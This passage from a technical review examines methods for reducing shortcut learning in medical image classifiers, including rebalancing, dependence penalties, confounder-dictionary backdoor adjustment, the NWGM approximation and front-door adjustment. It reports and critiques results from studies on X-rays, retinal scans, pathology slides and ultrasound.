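| Mutual information | 98% | 88% | 85% | 97% | 97% |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 97% | 86% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
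| MMD | 91% | 74% | 49% | 94% | 82% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97% | 82% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

Each method scored the same on the original X-rays as on the balanced ones. Every method scored 98% or 99% on the original retinal scans, none of which had the filter, so the flaw in ordinary training showed only on scans with the filter.

On the X-rays, rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the distance correlation penalty raised the inverted score from 84% to 85%, but the scores of both methods varied by 4 or 5 points between training runs. The penalty helped more on the retinal scans, where rebalancing alone averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 9 points, while the combination scored 98% with almost no variation.

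The distance-correlation penalty without rebalancing barely improved on ordinary training for the X-rays. This fits the conflict described above, because features that tracked effusion and sex perfectly would still agree on 95% of the training images, and the penalty would discourage that agreement. The same argument does not explain why mutual information worked so well without rebalancing.

Müller and Berens also measured leakage, meaning how well the confounder can be predicted from the features meant for the diagnosis. For each image in the balanced test set, they predicted the confounder from the 30 images with the most similar features. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

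| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 52% | 50% | 54% |
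| MMD | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% |

Rebalanced networks still encoded the confounder. On the digits, they encoded it slightly more than ordinary networks did, yet their AUROC on the inverted set was 97%. Rebalancing makes the confounder useless for predicting the diagnosis during training, but it does not remove the confounder from the network's features. This would matter if someone later trained a new classifier on the same features with confounded data.

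MMD with rebalancing leaked more than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. Müller and Berens suggest that the measure may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula compares the distribution of f_Y with that of f_Z, whereas Makar and colleagues compare the features of two groups of patients. If f_Y were an exact copy of f_Z, the two distributions would be identical and the penalty would be zero, even though each part could be predicted perfectly from the other. The poor result is therefore little evidence about how well MMD works when used as Makar and colleagues use it.

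The methods' benefit depended on the strength of the link in training. Müller and Berens varied the share of images with the usual combination and kept the inverted test fixed. On the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until the share exceeded 85%. At 95% most methods gained 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. On the retinal scans, gains began at 90% to 93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Adversarial training alone became worse on the X-rays above 90%, but with rebalancing it remained stable up to 98%.

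The methods also differ in training time. On the X-rays, ordinary training took 6 minutes, rebalancing 2, distance correlation with rebalancing 3, and mutual information 52. On the digits, mutual information took more than eight hours, compared with one minute for rebalancing. The rebalanced X-ray networks needed only two passes through the data, which may have helped them, since the effect of rebalancing can fade in longer training.

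*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, gave a similar ranking on the same X-ray task with a larger network, ResNet50. On the inverted set, AUROC was 46% for ordinary training, 53% for distance correlation, 67% for adversarial training, 80% for rebalancing and 88% for mutual information. Mutual information led rebalancing by 8 points, compared with 1 point in the 2026 study. The 2024 study did not combine penalties with rebalancing, so it could not have detected the improvement in distance correlation. Both studies drew on the same X-ray collection, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

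### Several confounders at once

Hospital data usually contain more than one confounder, and each additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of groups that rebalancing has to fill. Penalties might work better with several confounders. MIMM (Fay, Cobos and colleagues, 2023) penalises mutual information with a single confounder, and *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends it to several. The MIMM-X network divides its features into one part for the diagnosis and one for each confounder. A single estimator measures the mutual information between the diagnosis part and all the others together, so each extra confounder adds little computation.

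The researchers ran three experiments. The first predicted whether a brain scan came from a person under 51 or over 57, with sex and the source of the scan (a German or a British study) as confounders. The second detected pleural effusion on X-rays, with sex and age as confounders. In both, they linked each confounder to the label in 90% of the training images. The third repeated the X-ray task but linked only sex artificially, leaving age and other lung diseases as they occurred in the data. The table gives accuracy.

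| Method | Brain, inverted | Brain, balanced | X-ray (2 links), inverted | X-ray (2 links), balanced | X-ray (1 link), inverted | X-ray (1 link), balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 27.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% | 64.0% | 57.4% | 71.5% |
| Distance correlation | 41.7% | 73.4% | 42.2% | 69.0% | 54.9% | 70.9% |
| MIMM | 45.7% | 58.9% | 51.0% | 71.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Rebalancing | 81.9% | 87.3% | 70.3% | 76.4% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
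| MIMM-X | 82.8% | 82.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 70.2% | 72.9% |

Fay and colleagues emphasise that on the brain scans MIMM-X lost only 1.4 points between data with the training links and data with the links reversed, whereas rebalancing lost 9.9. But rebalancing was almost 5 points more accurate on the balanced brain scans, so a smaller drop does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. On the X-rays, the two methods were within 2 points of each other on both test sets.

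MIMM-X also depends on careful tuning of its loss. Sex and the source of the scan are much easier to recognise than age, so the full method adjusts the weight of each prediction task and learns how much weight to give each confounder. Without these two additions, accuracy on the balanced brain scans was 53.5%, barely better than guessing.

Fay and colleagues object to rebalancing mainly because oversampling increased the number of brain scans in training by 224%. Weighting the loss would avoid that increase. They also point out that rebalancing requires explicit knowledge of the confounders, although MIMM-X requires it too.

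### Induced links and real hospital data

In most of these image experiments, the researchers created the link themselves by selecting images. Müller and Berens justify their figure of 95% by citing the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues examined, where almost all the positive images came from a single source. Pooled hospital data can come close to this, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia images did.

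The link between confounder and disease can be much weaker within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the pneumonia rates in portable X-rays from the wards and the emergency department differed by only about 8 percentage points. The results on the digits and retinal scans suggest that correcting for a link this weak would help little, although it might still help when the disease is subtle.

The inverted tests also exaggerate the likely gain. Rebalancing improved AUROC for pleural effusion by 38 points when Müller and Berens reversed the disease's link with sex in the test data, but by only 9 points when they removed it. In the third MIMM-X experiment, where two of the three confounders kept their natural distribution, the best method was only 1.4 points more accurate on the balanced test than a network without a penalty.

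Real data may also contain shortcuts that nobody has identified. Müller and Berens controlled one known confounder at a time, and they caution, citing DeGrave and colleagues, that a network may rely on another spurious cue once developers remove the first. A hospital's scanner, markers and image borders can all reveal where an image came from. Rebalancing by hospital weakens the link between the diagnosis and all of these cues at once, whereas rebalancing by marker style can leave the scanner linked to the diagnosis.

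## Backdoor adjustment with confounders the network infers for itself

Exact backdoor adjustment and rebalancing both need a record of the confounder for every training case. Liu and colleagues point out that backdoor adjustment is hard to apply directly in machine learning because the confounder is unobserved. In many medical imaging papers, the network therefore infers the confounder from the images. It splits its features into one part that the developers call causal and another that they call confounding. It then stores or samples the confounding parts, combines them with the causal parts of other images, and averages over the combinations. The papers present the result as an estimate of P(Y|do(X)).

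### Confounder dictionaries

The approach came from research on everyday photographs. In *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict which objects appear near a given object. Toilets usually appear with sinks, so a network can base its predictions about toilets on sinks. The remedy, as they describe it, is to "borrow" objects from other photographs and "put" them around the toilet.

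Wang and colleagues could not list every confounder, so they used a fixed table called a confounder dictionary. It had one row for each of 80 kinds of object, containing the network's average features for that kind. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) had already used a dictionary whose rows the network learned during training. Wang and colleagues recognised that some rows might be colliders, and they discarded training samples where a separate statistical test suggested a collider.

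Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Bag Multi-Instance Learning On Whole-Slide Pathological Images*, brought the dictionary to tissue slides. Their example of a confounder is stain colour, where most tissue on cancerous slides happens to be pink and most on healthy slides purple. The method has three steps:

1. Cut each slide into patches and train a network in the ordinary way to summarise them as one list of numbers, B.
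2. Sort the summaries of the training slides into K clusters and average each cluster. The averages c₁ to c_K form the dictionary.
3. Train the network again, giving it a weighted sum of the dictionary entries alongside B.

Lin and colleagues argue that the clusters will reflect visual biases such as staining. They also assume that every entry is equally common, so P(cᵢ) = 1/K. This assumption may do little harm, because wrong weights need not change how exact adjustment ranks patients, and it matters much less than whether the clusters are confounders at all.

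### Replacing an average of outputs by the output at an average

The backdoor formula requires one prediction for each value of the confounder, followed by an average. To save time, most of these methods use the normalised weighted geometric mean (NWGM), which needs only one prediction:

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\text{softmax}\big(f(x,z)\big) \approx \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_z P(z)\,f(x,z)\Big)$$

Here f gives a score for each diagnosis, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two diagnoses, this amounts to averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities.

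The backdoor average and the NWGM can differ considerably. In the running example, the probability of disease for an image with the true sign is 0.973 at hospital A and 0.308 at B, so the backdoor average is 0.64. The NWGM uses the geometric mean of the odds, 36 and 0.44, which is 4, or a probability of 0.80. This is the correct probability when disease and hospital are unlinked, but only because the disease rates of 90% and 10% are symmetrical. With rates of 50% and 1%, the NWGM is 0.29 and the backdoor average is 0.42, while the correct probability in the unlinked population is 0.58.

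Dropout already used this approximation, replacing the average output of many thinned networks with the output of one rescaled network. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) explained that one pass through the rescaled network gives the geometric mean exactly for a single softmax layer, but only approximately for deeper networks with nonlinear units. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) called the quality of this approximation to the average output "largely unknown", and *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) showed that the geometric and arithmetic means correspond to different models.

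*Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (2025) argues that the approximation for causal adjustment is justified when there are many samples of the confounder or when the output varies little between its values. However, more samples do not bring the two averages closer together. Small variation in the output does, but it also means that the confounder hardly affects the prediction, so there is little to adjust for.

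Moving the average inside the network creates a further problem. If the weights are fixed, the average dictionary entry is the same for every image. A linear layer can then only add a constant to the scores, which cannot change how it ranks patients. Lin and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each entry by an attention weight αᵢ, which the network calculates from the slide:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) \approx P\Big(Y \,\Big|\, B \oplus \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i c_i\Big)$$

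where ⊕ means joining two lists. The weights now depend on the image, as P(z|x) does in ordinary conditioning, whereas the backdoor formula requires P(z). Wang and colleagues themselves advise against feeding their features directly into networks built on self-attention, because self-attention "implicitly applies P(Y|X)".

The methods also differ in training. Landeiro and Culotta fit P(y|x, z) using each case's recorded z, and average over z only when they classify a new case. A dictionary method instead trains the averaged output to match the diagnoses. Since the network calculates everything from the image, the output with the lowest cross-entropy on the training data is P(y|x), including the influence of the scanner mark. The network's structure may prevent it from reaching that solution, but moving towards it still lowers the loss.

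### Nie and colleagues' chest X-ray network

Nie and colleagues use random mixing instead of a dictionary. Their causal graph has four variables: the image data D, the causal features X, the confounding features C and the network's prediction Y. D points to X and C, which both point to Y. The backdoor path is X ← D → C → Y, so adjusting for C would block it. C is therefore whatever in the image misleads the network, rather than the hospital. Their examples include medical devices and letters printed on the X-ray.

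The network turns the image into a grid of features, with one list of numbers for each location. For each disease, an attention module gives every location a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The causal features are the weighted sum of these lists. The confounding features are computed the same way but use one minus each weight, so a location with an attention weight of 0.1 has a weight of 0.9 in the confounding features.

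Three losses then train the two branches:

- The first is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a diagnosis made from the causal features.
- The second pushes the diagnosis made from the confounding features towards equal probabilities for all diseases.
- The third adds the confounding features of a randomly chosen image j to the causal features of image i and asks a classifier Φ for the diagnosis of image i:

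$$L_{\text{mix}} = -\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_i \log \Phi\big(h_i^{\text{causal}} + h_j^{\text{conf}}\big)$$

The total loss is the first loss plus the other two, each multiplied by a weight. Nie and colleagues say that the confounders are hard to obtain in medicine, so they assume a uniform distribution. Their printed formula for the second loss has a minus sign, which would push the predictions away from equal probabilities. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the method they cite for this loss doesn't have one.

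On ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection of X-rays labelled for 14 diseases, the network achieved a mean AUROC of 85.7% (95% confidence interval 84.9% to 86.4%), compared with 85.0% for the best earlier method in the paper's table. It did better than that method on pleural effusion (91% against 88%) but worse on nodules (76% against 79%) and pleural thickening (77% against 81%).

In an ablation study, adding the causal module raised the mean AUROC from 81.2% to 83.3% without the additional feature-learning module, and from 82.4% to 85.7% with it. These gains are larger than the network's lead over earlier work. But the causal module contains both the branches and the mixing, so the comparison does not show how much the mixing contributed.

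Nie and colleagues announce experiments on two large public datasets but report results for only this one. They used its official split, so the training and test images came from the same institution. A network that relied on chest drains to detect pneumothorax would score well on such a test, because most of the NIH pneumothorax cases that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had a drain. A higher AUROC here could therefore reflect either less reliance on shortcuts or more.

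### What ends up in the confounding branch

Backdoor adjustment would need the confounding branch to contain the shortcuts, but the second loss discourages this by penalising accurate prediction of the diagnosis from that branch. In the running example, the scanner mark matches the diagnosis in 82% of training images, so a classifier that reads the mark from the confounding branch can predict the diagnosis well.

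The network can reduce the penalty in two ways. The classifier on the confounding branch can give equal probabilities whatever its input, so the loss doesn't restrict what the branch contains. Or the network can remove the mark from the confounding branch, but the mark can remain in the causal branch, where using it lowers the first loss. In Nie and colleagues' training curves, the performance of the confounding classifier first rose and then fell, as one would expect if the branch lost information about the diagnosis of the kind a strong shortcut would have carried.

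Using attention to separate the branches also assumes that the disease and the confounder appear in different parts of the image. This is reasonable for a letter in the corner of an X-ray, but not for a scanner's contrast, which affects the same pixels as the disease.

Mixing could still help if the confounding branch did contain the mark. Suppose each branch represents the mark as +1 or −1. Adding the value from a random image gives 0 half of the time, which reveals nothing about the original image's mark. Predicting from the mark is then correct in only 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 50% = 66% of the mixed cases. The sign, if it appears only in the causal branch, is still correct in 80%, so relying more on it would improve the network's accuracy. But if the confounding branch also contains the sign, mixing reduces the sign's accuracy to 65% and removes this advantage. This is a real possibility, because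 weighting the confounding branch by one minus the attention lets in most of the image's content.

### What images and diagnoses cannot determine

The difficulty extends beyond one choice of loss. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that try to separate the independent factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape and colour, without labels. It proved that this is impossible unless the method and the data satisfy further assumptions.

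For example, suppose disease severity and scanner contrast are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow that bell curve, so the same images could have come from either pair of factors. A method that uses only the images cannot determine whether it has found severity and contrast or two mixtures of them. The theorem shows that such alternatives exist for any set of independent continuous factors.

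Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the well-separated models without labels for the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure favouring the correct separation, which the theorem does not rule out.

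Diagnostic networks have labels for the disease, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but these labels are not enough to identify the confounder. In the running example with disease rates of 87.5% and 12.5%, the sign and the mark predict the diagnosis equally well. If nobody recorded the hospital, exchanging the sign and the mark leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so no method could determine from the data alone which of the two to call confounding.

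*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes a similar argument about inferring environments, which are groups of data, such as data from different hospitals, across which the spurious correlation differs. If two different sets of environments produce the same pooled training data, any algorithm must fail on one of them. In its experiments, two methods that infer environments performed worse than ordinary training.

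Other information can help distinguish the shortcut from the stable features. *ZIN* (2022) gives conditions under which additional recorded variables are enough to identify the features with a stable link to the label. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) instead uses the predictions of a model that relies on the shortcut to divide the cases into groups. According to the paper, the ideal division requires knowing the shortcut or having a model that depends on it alone. In the running example, ordinary training provides roughly such a model when the disease rates are 90% and 10%, because the best classifier follows the mark whenever the features disagree. At 85% and 15%, the best classifier follows the sign in those cases, so the same procedure could treat the sign as the shortcut.

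### Evidence that mixing and dictionaries help

A method can improve predictions without computing the formula that inspired it. The best evidence for mixing comes from *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2022), whose design Nie and colleagues adapted. Its method classifies graphs, which are networks of connected points such as molecules. In the artificial data, each graph joined one of four shapes, which determined the label, to an irrelevant part. In the most biased training sets, 90% of the "house" shapes came with a tree, compared with 10% of the other shapes, or the reverse. The test set had no such correlation.

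| Base model | No bias in training | With mixing | House usually with tree | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.9% | 95.1% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| GIN | 96.7% | 96.9% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| GAT | 92.7% | 96.7% | 87.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy clearly improved under bias, but for GCN and GAT the full method also added about 4 points when the training data had no bias and there was no confounding to remove. Much of that gain must come from a general benefit, such as making the classifier less sensitive to random changes in its features. When Sui and colleagues turned off only the random mixing, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above that of the plain GCN.

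The causal part was also easier to separate in their task than in most medical images, because the shape determined the label completely and occupied different points from the tree. Sui and colleagues argue that the causal part contains more information about the label than the whole input does, and so will not grow to include all of it. The first claim cannot be true, because a part of the input never contains more information than the whole.

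*The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training* (Pereira, Verdelho and colleagues, 2025) tests dictionaries on other hospitals. It applies Lin and colleagues' method to six models that detect breast cancer metastases on tissue slides. Two treat a slide as an unordered collection of patches, while the other four also use a graph of which patches or regions are neighbours. The data came from five Dutch centres, and each model was tested on one centre after training on the others. The table shows the average AUROC.

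| Model | Without dictionary | With dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 79.0% | 85.2% |
| DSMIL | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| Patch graph + ABMIL | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| Patch graph + DSMIL | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Region graph + ABMIL | 74.2% | 70.6% |
| Region graph + DSMIL | 77.2% | 72.2% |

The dictionary helped both plain models and hurt all four graph models. Pereira and colleagues conclude that graphs alone achieve the robustness they had expected from the adjustment, although a plain model with a dictionary had the highest score in the table. Standard deviations ranged from 3 to 12 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

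They also examined the dictionary's contents. For a graph model with ABMIL, one cluster contained only normal slides and the other only slides with tumours, so the supposed confounder was the diagnosis itself. Exact adjustment for such a variable gives every patient the same estimate, as Landeiro and Culotta found with the Canadian parliament, and the AUROC would be 50%. The graph models with dictionaries scored far above that, which is further evidence that the network does something other than backdoor adjustment. *CouCE* (2026), which uses a dictionary for image comparison, similarly notes that an unfiltered dictionary risks absorbing features that images of a class share.

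### Skin lesions, endoscopy and question answering

Three more recent systems differ in what they put in the dictionary. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies skin lesions. *Multimodal Causality-Driven Representation Learning for Generalizable Medical Image Segmentation* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) outlines lesions in endoscopic images. *Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) answers written questions about medical images.

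| System | What stands in for the confounder | Comparison methods | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 50 learned "spurious prototypes" | ten, including standard networks and methods for robustness | official splits of the three training datasets |
| Liang and colleagues | 12 written descriptions of imaging conditions | an unmodified baseline, StyLIP and BiomedCoOp | a dataset left out of training |
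| Xu and colleagues | 64 clusters of image regions, plus frequent medical terms | twelve on the ordinary datasets, eight on the re-split one | official splits, and one dataset re-split to change how common each answer is |

Jia and colleagues use two encoders and penalise the mutual information between their outputs. They call their averaging step NWGM, but their formula averages the softmax outputs, which is closer to the backdoor formula. Balanced accuracy was 80.5%, 75.0% and 70.0% on the three datasets. Removing the averaging step lowered it by 3.5 to 4 points, so the step helped on familiar data.

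Jia and colleagues report the purity of the causal prototypes, meaning how consistently each one matches a single class, as evidence that they are free of artefacts. But a shortcut can also be pure, because if rulers appeared only beside melanomas, a prototype of a ruler would match melanoma perfectly. It would have been more informative to train on two of the three datasets and test on the third, which consists of smartphone photographs, using the diagnoses they share.

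Liang and colleagues chose the confounders themselves instead of leaving the choice to the network. With advice from clinical experts, they wrote descriptions of blur, lighting, imaging technique, distance, and mucus or blood on the surface. A pretrained model that links images and text turns these descriptions into the dictionary, and attention sets the weight of each one for a given image. The objection about causal direction may also be weaker for this task, because people usually draw the outlines after looking at the image.

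Their system is the only one of the three tested on separately collected datasets. They trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth. The five datasets cover the airways, the larynx and the bowel. They measured the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas. With the largest image encoder, the average score was 81.6%, compared with 79.4% for BiomedCoOp and 75.1% for the baseline. Increasing the number of descriptions from 3 to 12 raised the average from 76.7% to 81.6%, and 15 descriptions gave 81.4%.

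It is harder to say which component produced the gain. The experiment that removes components gives 88.5% for the full method and 69.4% for the baseline, which does not match the main results. The training loss also pulls each image's features towards the average text description of its lesion type under all 12 conditions. This could make the features less sensitive to imaging conditions even if the attention step did not perform backdoor adjustment.

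Xu and colleagues take their image clusters from "pathologically meaningful areas" and their terms from organs, symptoms and diagnostic verbs. They give lung opacities and an enlarged heart as examples of visual confounders. A doctor may be asking about these findings, so adjusting for them exactly could remove the evidence needed for the answer. The weights they describe as prior probabilities also come from attention to the image and the question.

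On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, adding only the dictionary module raised accuracy from 78.3% to 80.9%. The full system, which also constructs an instrumental variable to deal with unobserved confounders, reached 82.5%, and replacing its dictionary with random numbers reduced this to 76.5%. The dictionary evidently helped, but a table of common medical findings could help a network answer medical questions whether or not the findings are confounders.

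The full system scored 52.9% on the re-split dataset, SLAKE-CP, against 49.2% for the best earlier method. The improvement suggests that the system relies somewhat less on which answers were common in training. However, it scored 88.6% on the original SLAKE dataset, and the drop of 35.7 points is nearly ten times its lead over the earlier method. SLAKE-CP also uses the same images and questions as the original, so the test does not show how the system would handle another hospital's scanners.

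## Front-door adjustment when the confounder is not recorded

Researchers cannot reliably check whether a network has inferred the right confounder from its images. Front-door adjustment uses a mediator (M) instead of the confounder. The mediator is a recorded variable that carries the whole effect of X on Y.

### Three conditions and a formula

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, illustrated the method with smoking (X), lung cancer (Y) and the tar in a person's lungs (M). An unrecorded gene (Z) opens the backdoor path smoking ← gene → cancer, but data on tar are enough to estimate the effect of smoking if three conditions hold:

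1. The mediator intercepts every directed path from X to Y. Smoking must cause cancer only through tar.
2. No open backdoor path connects X and M. The gene must not affect tar except through smoking.
3. X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y. The path here is tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, and conditioning on smoking blocks it.

Liu and colleagues describe the method as two backdoor adjustments in a row. The first estimates the effect of X on M. By condition 2 there is nothing to adjust for, so P(m|do(x)) = P(m|x). The second estimates the effect of M on Y and uses X as the variable to adjust for:

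$$P(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\,P(x').$$

The symbol x′ runs over every value of X in the population, whatever value x the person in question has. Condition 1 then allows the two effects to be chained:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\,P(x').$$

Pearl's proof removes the unrecorded gene, z, from the formula. If the gene were recorded, the inner sum would be P(y|m,z)P(z) summed over z, where P(z) is an average of P(z|x′) over smokers and non-smokers. Tar is independent of the gene among people with the same smoking habit, and cancer is independent of smoking given tar and the gene. The sum of P(y|m,z)P(z|x′) over z is therefore P(y|m,x′), which contains only recorded variables.

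### A numerical example

Suppose half the population smokes, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. To keep the arithmetic simple, the cancer rates below are invented and much higher than real ones.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| No tar | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The observed cancer rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 among smokers and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33 among non-smokers, a difference of 0.44. Front-door adjustment replaces the rates in each column with the averages on the right:

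P(cancer | do(smoking)) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67

P(cancer | do(no smoking)) = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43.

Smoking therefore raises the risk by 0.24, and the other 0.20 of the observed difference is confounding. We can confirm this with a hidden gene that fits these figures. Suppose 75% of smokers and 25% of non-smokers carry the gene, and it raises the cancer rate from 0.5 to 0.9 in people with tar and from 0.2 to 0.6 in people without. Half the population carries the gene, so averaging over it gives cancer rates of 0.7 with tar and 0.4 without, the same values the formula gave without using the gene.

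The calculation depends on the few smokers without tar and the few non-smokers with it. Pearl's definition of an identifiable effect assumes overlap, meaning that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. If all smokers had tar and no non-smoker did, we could estimate the rates of 0.8 and 0.3 from the data, but not those of 0.6 and 0.5. The effect of smoking could then be anything from −0.25 to 0.75, depending on the two missing rates.

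The conditions are demanding even without this problem. The tutorial *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls the front-door criterion "rarely used in practice". *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard criterion as difficult to satisfy.

### A mediator that radiologists recorded

Disease causes the image, so a natural mediator for diagnosis lies between the two. *Mechanism Learning* applies the front-door formula from disease to image. It uses the front-door weights from causal bootstrapping to resample the images for each diagnosis, then trains an ordinary classifier on the resampled images.

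Front-door adjustment can work in an artificial test, where a classifier had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and the 6s in the training data tended to have brighter backgrounds. The mediator was the digit actually drawn, which depended on the label partly by chance, so both digits occurred under each label. With ordinary training, a simple classifier was right for 95% of test images with the brightness link but only 74% without it. After front-door resampling, its accuracy was 93% with the link and 92% without it.

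The medical test used 82 CT scans of the head, each with 36 slices. The classifier had to recognise five kinds of bleeding inside the skull, or the absence of bleeding. Two radiologists had marked the bleeding on each slice. The marked region served as the mediator, after a network compressed it to ten numbers.

| Training | Accuracy on original test slices | Accuracy on resampled test slices |
|---|---|---|
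| Ordinary | 91% | 64% |
| Front-door | 87% | 84% |

No CT images free of confounding were available, so the researchers made the second test set with the same front-door resampling they had used for training. None of the test images came from a separate source. The resampling labels each image with the diagnosis it was drawn for, which may differ from the patient's actual diagnosis. If the marked regions of two kinds of bleeding look alike, a slice showing one can be labelled as the other, and a network that recognises the actual bleeding will count as wrong. The 64% may therefore reflect changed labels as well as the loss of shortcuts.

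The mediator is a reasonable choice because a scanner's settings do not change where a patient bled. It would still violate condition 2 if, for example, older patients had different kinds of bleeding and also larger bleeds of each kind.

### How imaging networks imitate the formula

Most papers on imaging networks that cite front-door adjustment apply it in the other direction, from image (X) to diagnosis (Y), and use one of the network's internal features as the mediator. The idea came from work on everyday pictures, such as *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020), which suggested visual attention as a mediator between a photograph and its caption.

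An exact calculation would have to combine the patient's feature m with every image x′ in the population. *Causality is all you need* (2023) sets out a common shortcut, which uses the geometric-mean approximation to move both sums inside the network:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) \approx \text{softmax}\big(f(\mathbb{E}[X'],\ \mathbb{E}[M])\big).$$

The network then needs only an average input and an average mediator. *Bridge* (2026) also reduces the task to these two averages. *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026) stores a "global" dictionary of features to represent P(x′) and a second dictionary for the mediator. It estimates both averages with attention, on the grounds that the space of possible inputs is too large for a direct calculation.

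Attention makes the weights depend on the current image, as in the dictionary methods for backdoor adjustment, but the formula requires the same P(x′) for every image. In the smoking example, if the inner average gave a weight of 0.9 to people with the same smoking habit and 0.1 to the others, the estimated effect would be 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40, close to the uncorrected 0.44.

### Multi-view features and mixed prototypes

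Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed Prototype Correction for Causal Inference in Medical Image Classification*, built one of the first such systems for diagnosis. It starts from ResNet18 and adds four steps:

1. Several small attention modules each summarise the image as a list of numbers, called a view. The views together are the mediator.
2. For each diagnosis, the program averages each view over the training images with that diagnosis. These averages are the prototypes.
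3. It makes a mixed prototype by taking each view at random either from the image's own diagnosis or from another one. The mixed prototype stands in for x′, because nobody could collect every lesion that might occur.
4. It combines the image's views with the mixed prototype through attention and trains the classifier on the result.

The training target also depends on "information purity", the share of the mixed prototype that comes from the correct diagnosis, and "maturity", which grows as training proceeds.

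*Prototype-Enhanced Multi-View Learning for Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Classification* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same design in PEMV-thyroid, which separates benign from malignant nodules. Both groups added the components one at a time, and the table gives the resulting accuracy. The first two datasets are from Zhang and colleagues and the last two from Chen and colleagues. The strongest competitor was usually Fishr, which is designed to make the network learn in the same way from different groups of data.

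| Version | COVID-19, CT | Lymph node spread, ultrasound | Thyroid, TN3K | Thyroid, TN5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.4% | 80.9% | 79.7% | 85.7% |
| + views | 95.5% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| + prototype correction | 95.7% | 85.0% | 78.7% | 85.1% |
| + information purity | 95.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 86.1% |
| Full method | 96.1% | 85.6% | 82.1% | 86.5% |
| Best competing method | 96.1% | 84.3% | 79.7% | 85.8% |

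The prototype correction is supposed to carry out the front-door adjustment. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the lymph node images, where the standard deviation between runs was 2.7 points, and made little difference on the CT images. It lowered accuracy by about a point on both thyroid datasets. PEMV-thyroid outperformed ResNet18 on TN3K only when the full method was used, so the gain is hard to attribute to the correction alone.

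That lead also depended on the number of views. With three views, PEMV-thyroid scored 82.1% on TN3K, but with five it scored 78.9%, slightly below ResNet18. The three-view scores in this comparison are identical to the final test scores, which suggests that Chen and colleagues used the test images to choose the number of views. If so, the 82.1% is somewhat inflated.

In their abstract, they emphasise gains in "cross-device and cross-domain evaluation scenarios". But in each experiment they trained and tested on images from the same collection, either TN3K or TN5000. Each collection includes images from various devices, but training on one and testing on the other would have been a stronger test. They could have done this because both collections have benign and malignant labels.

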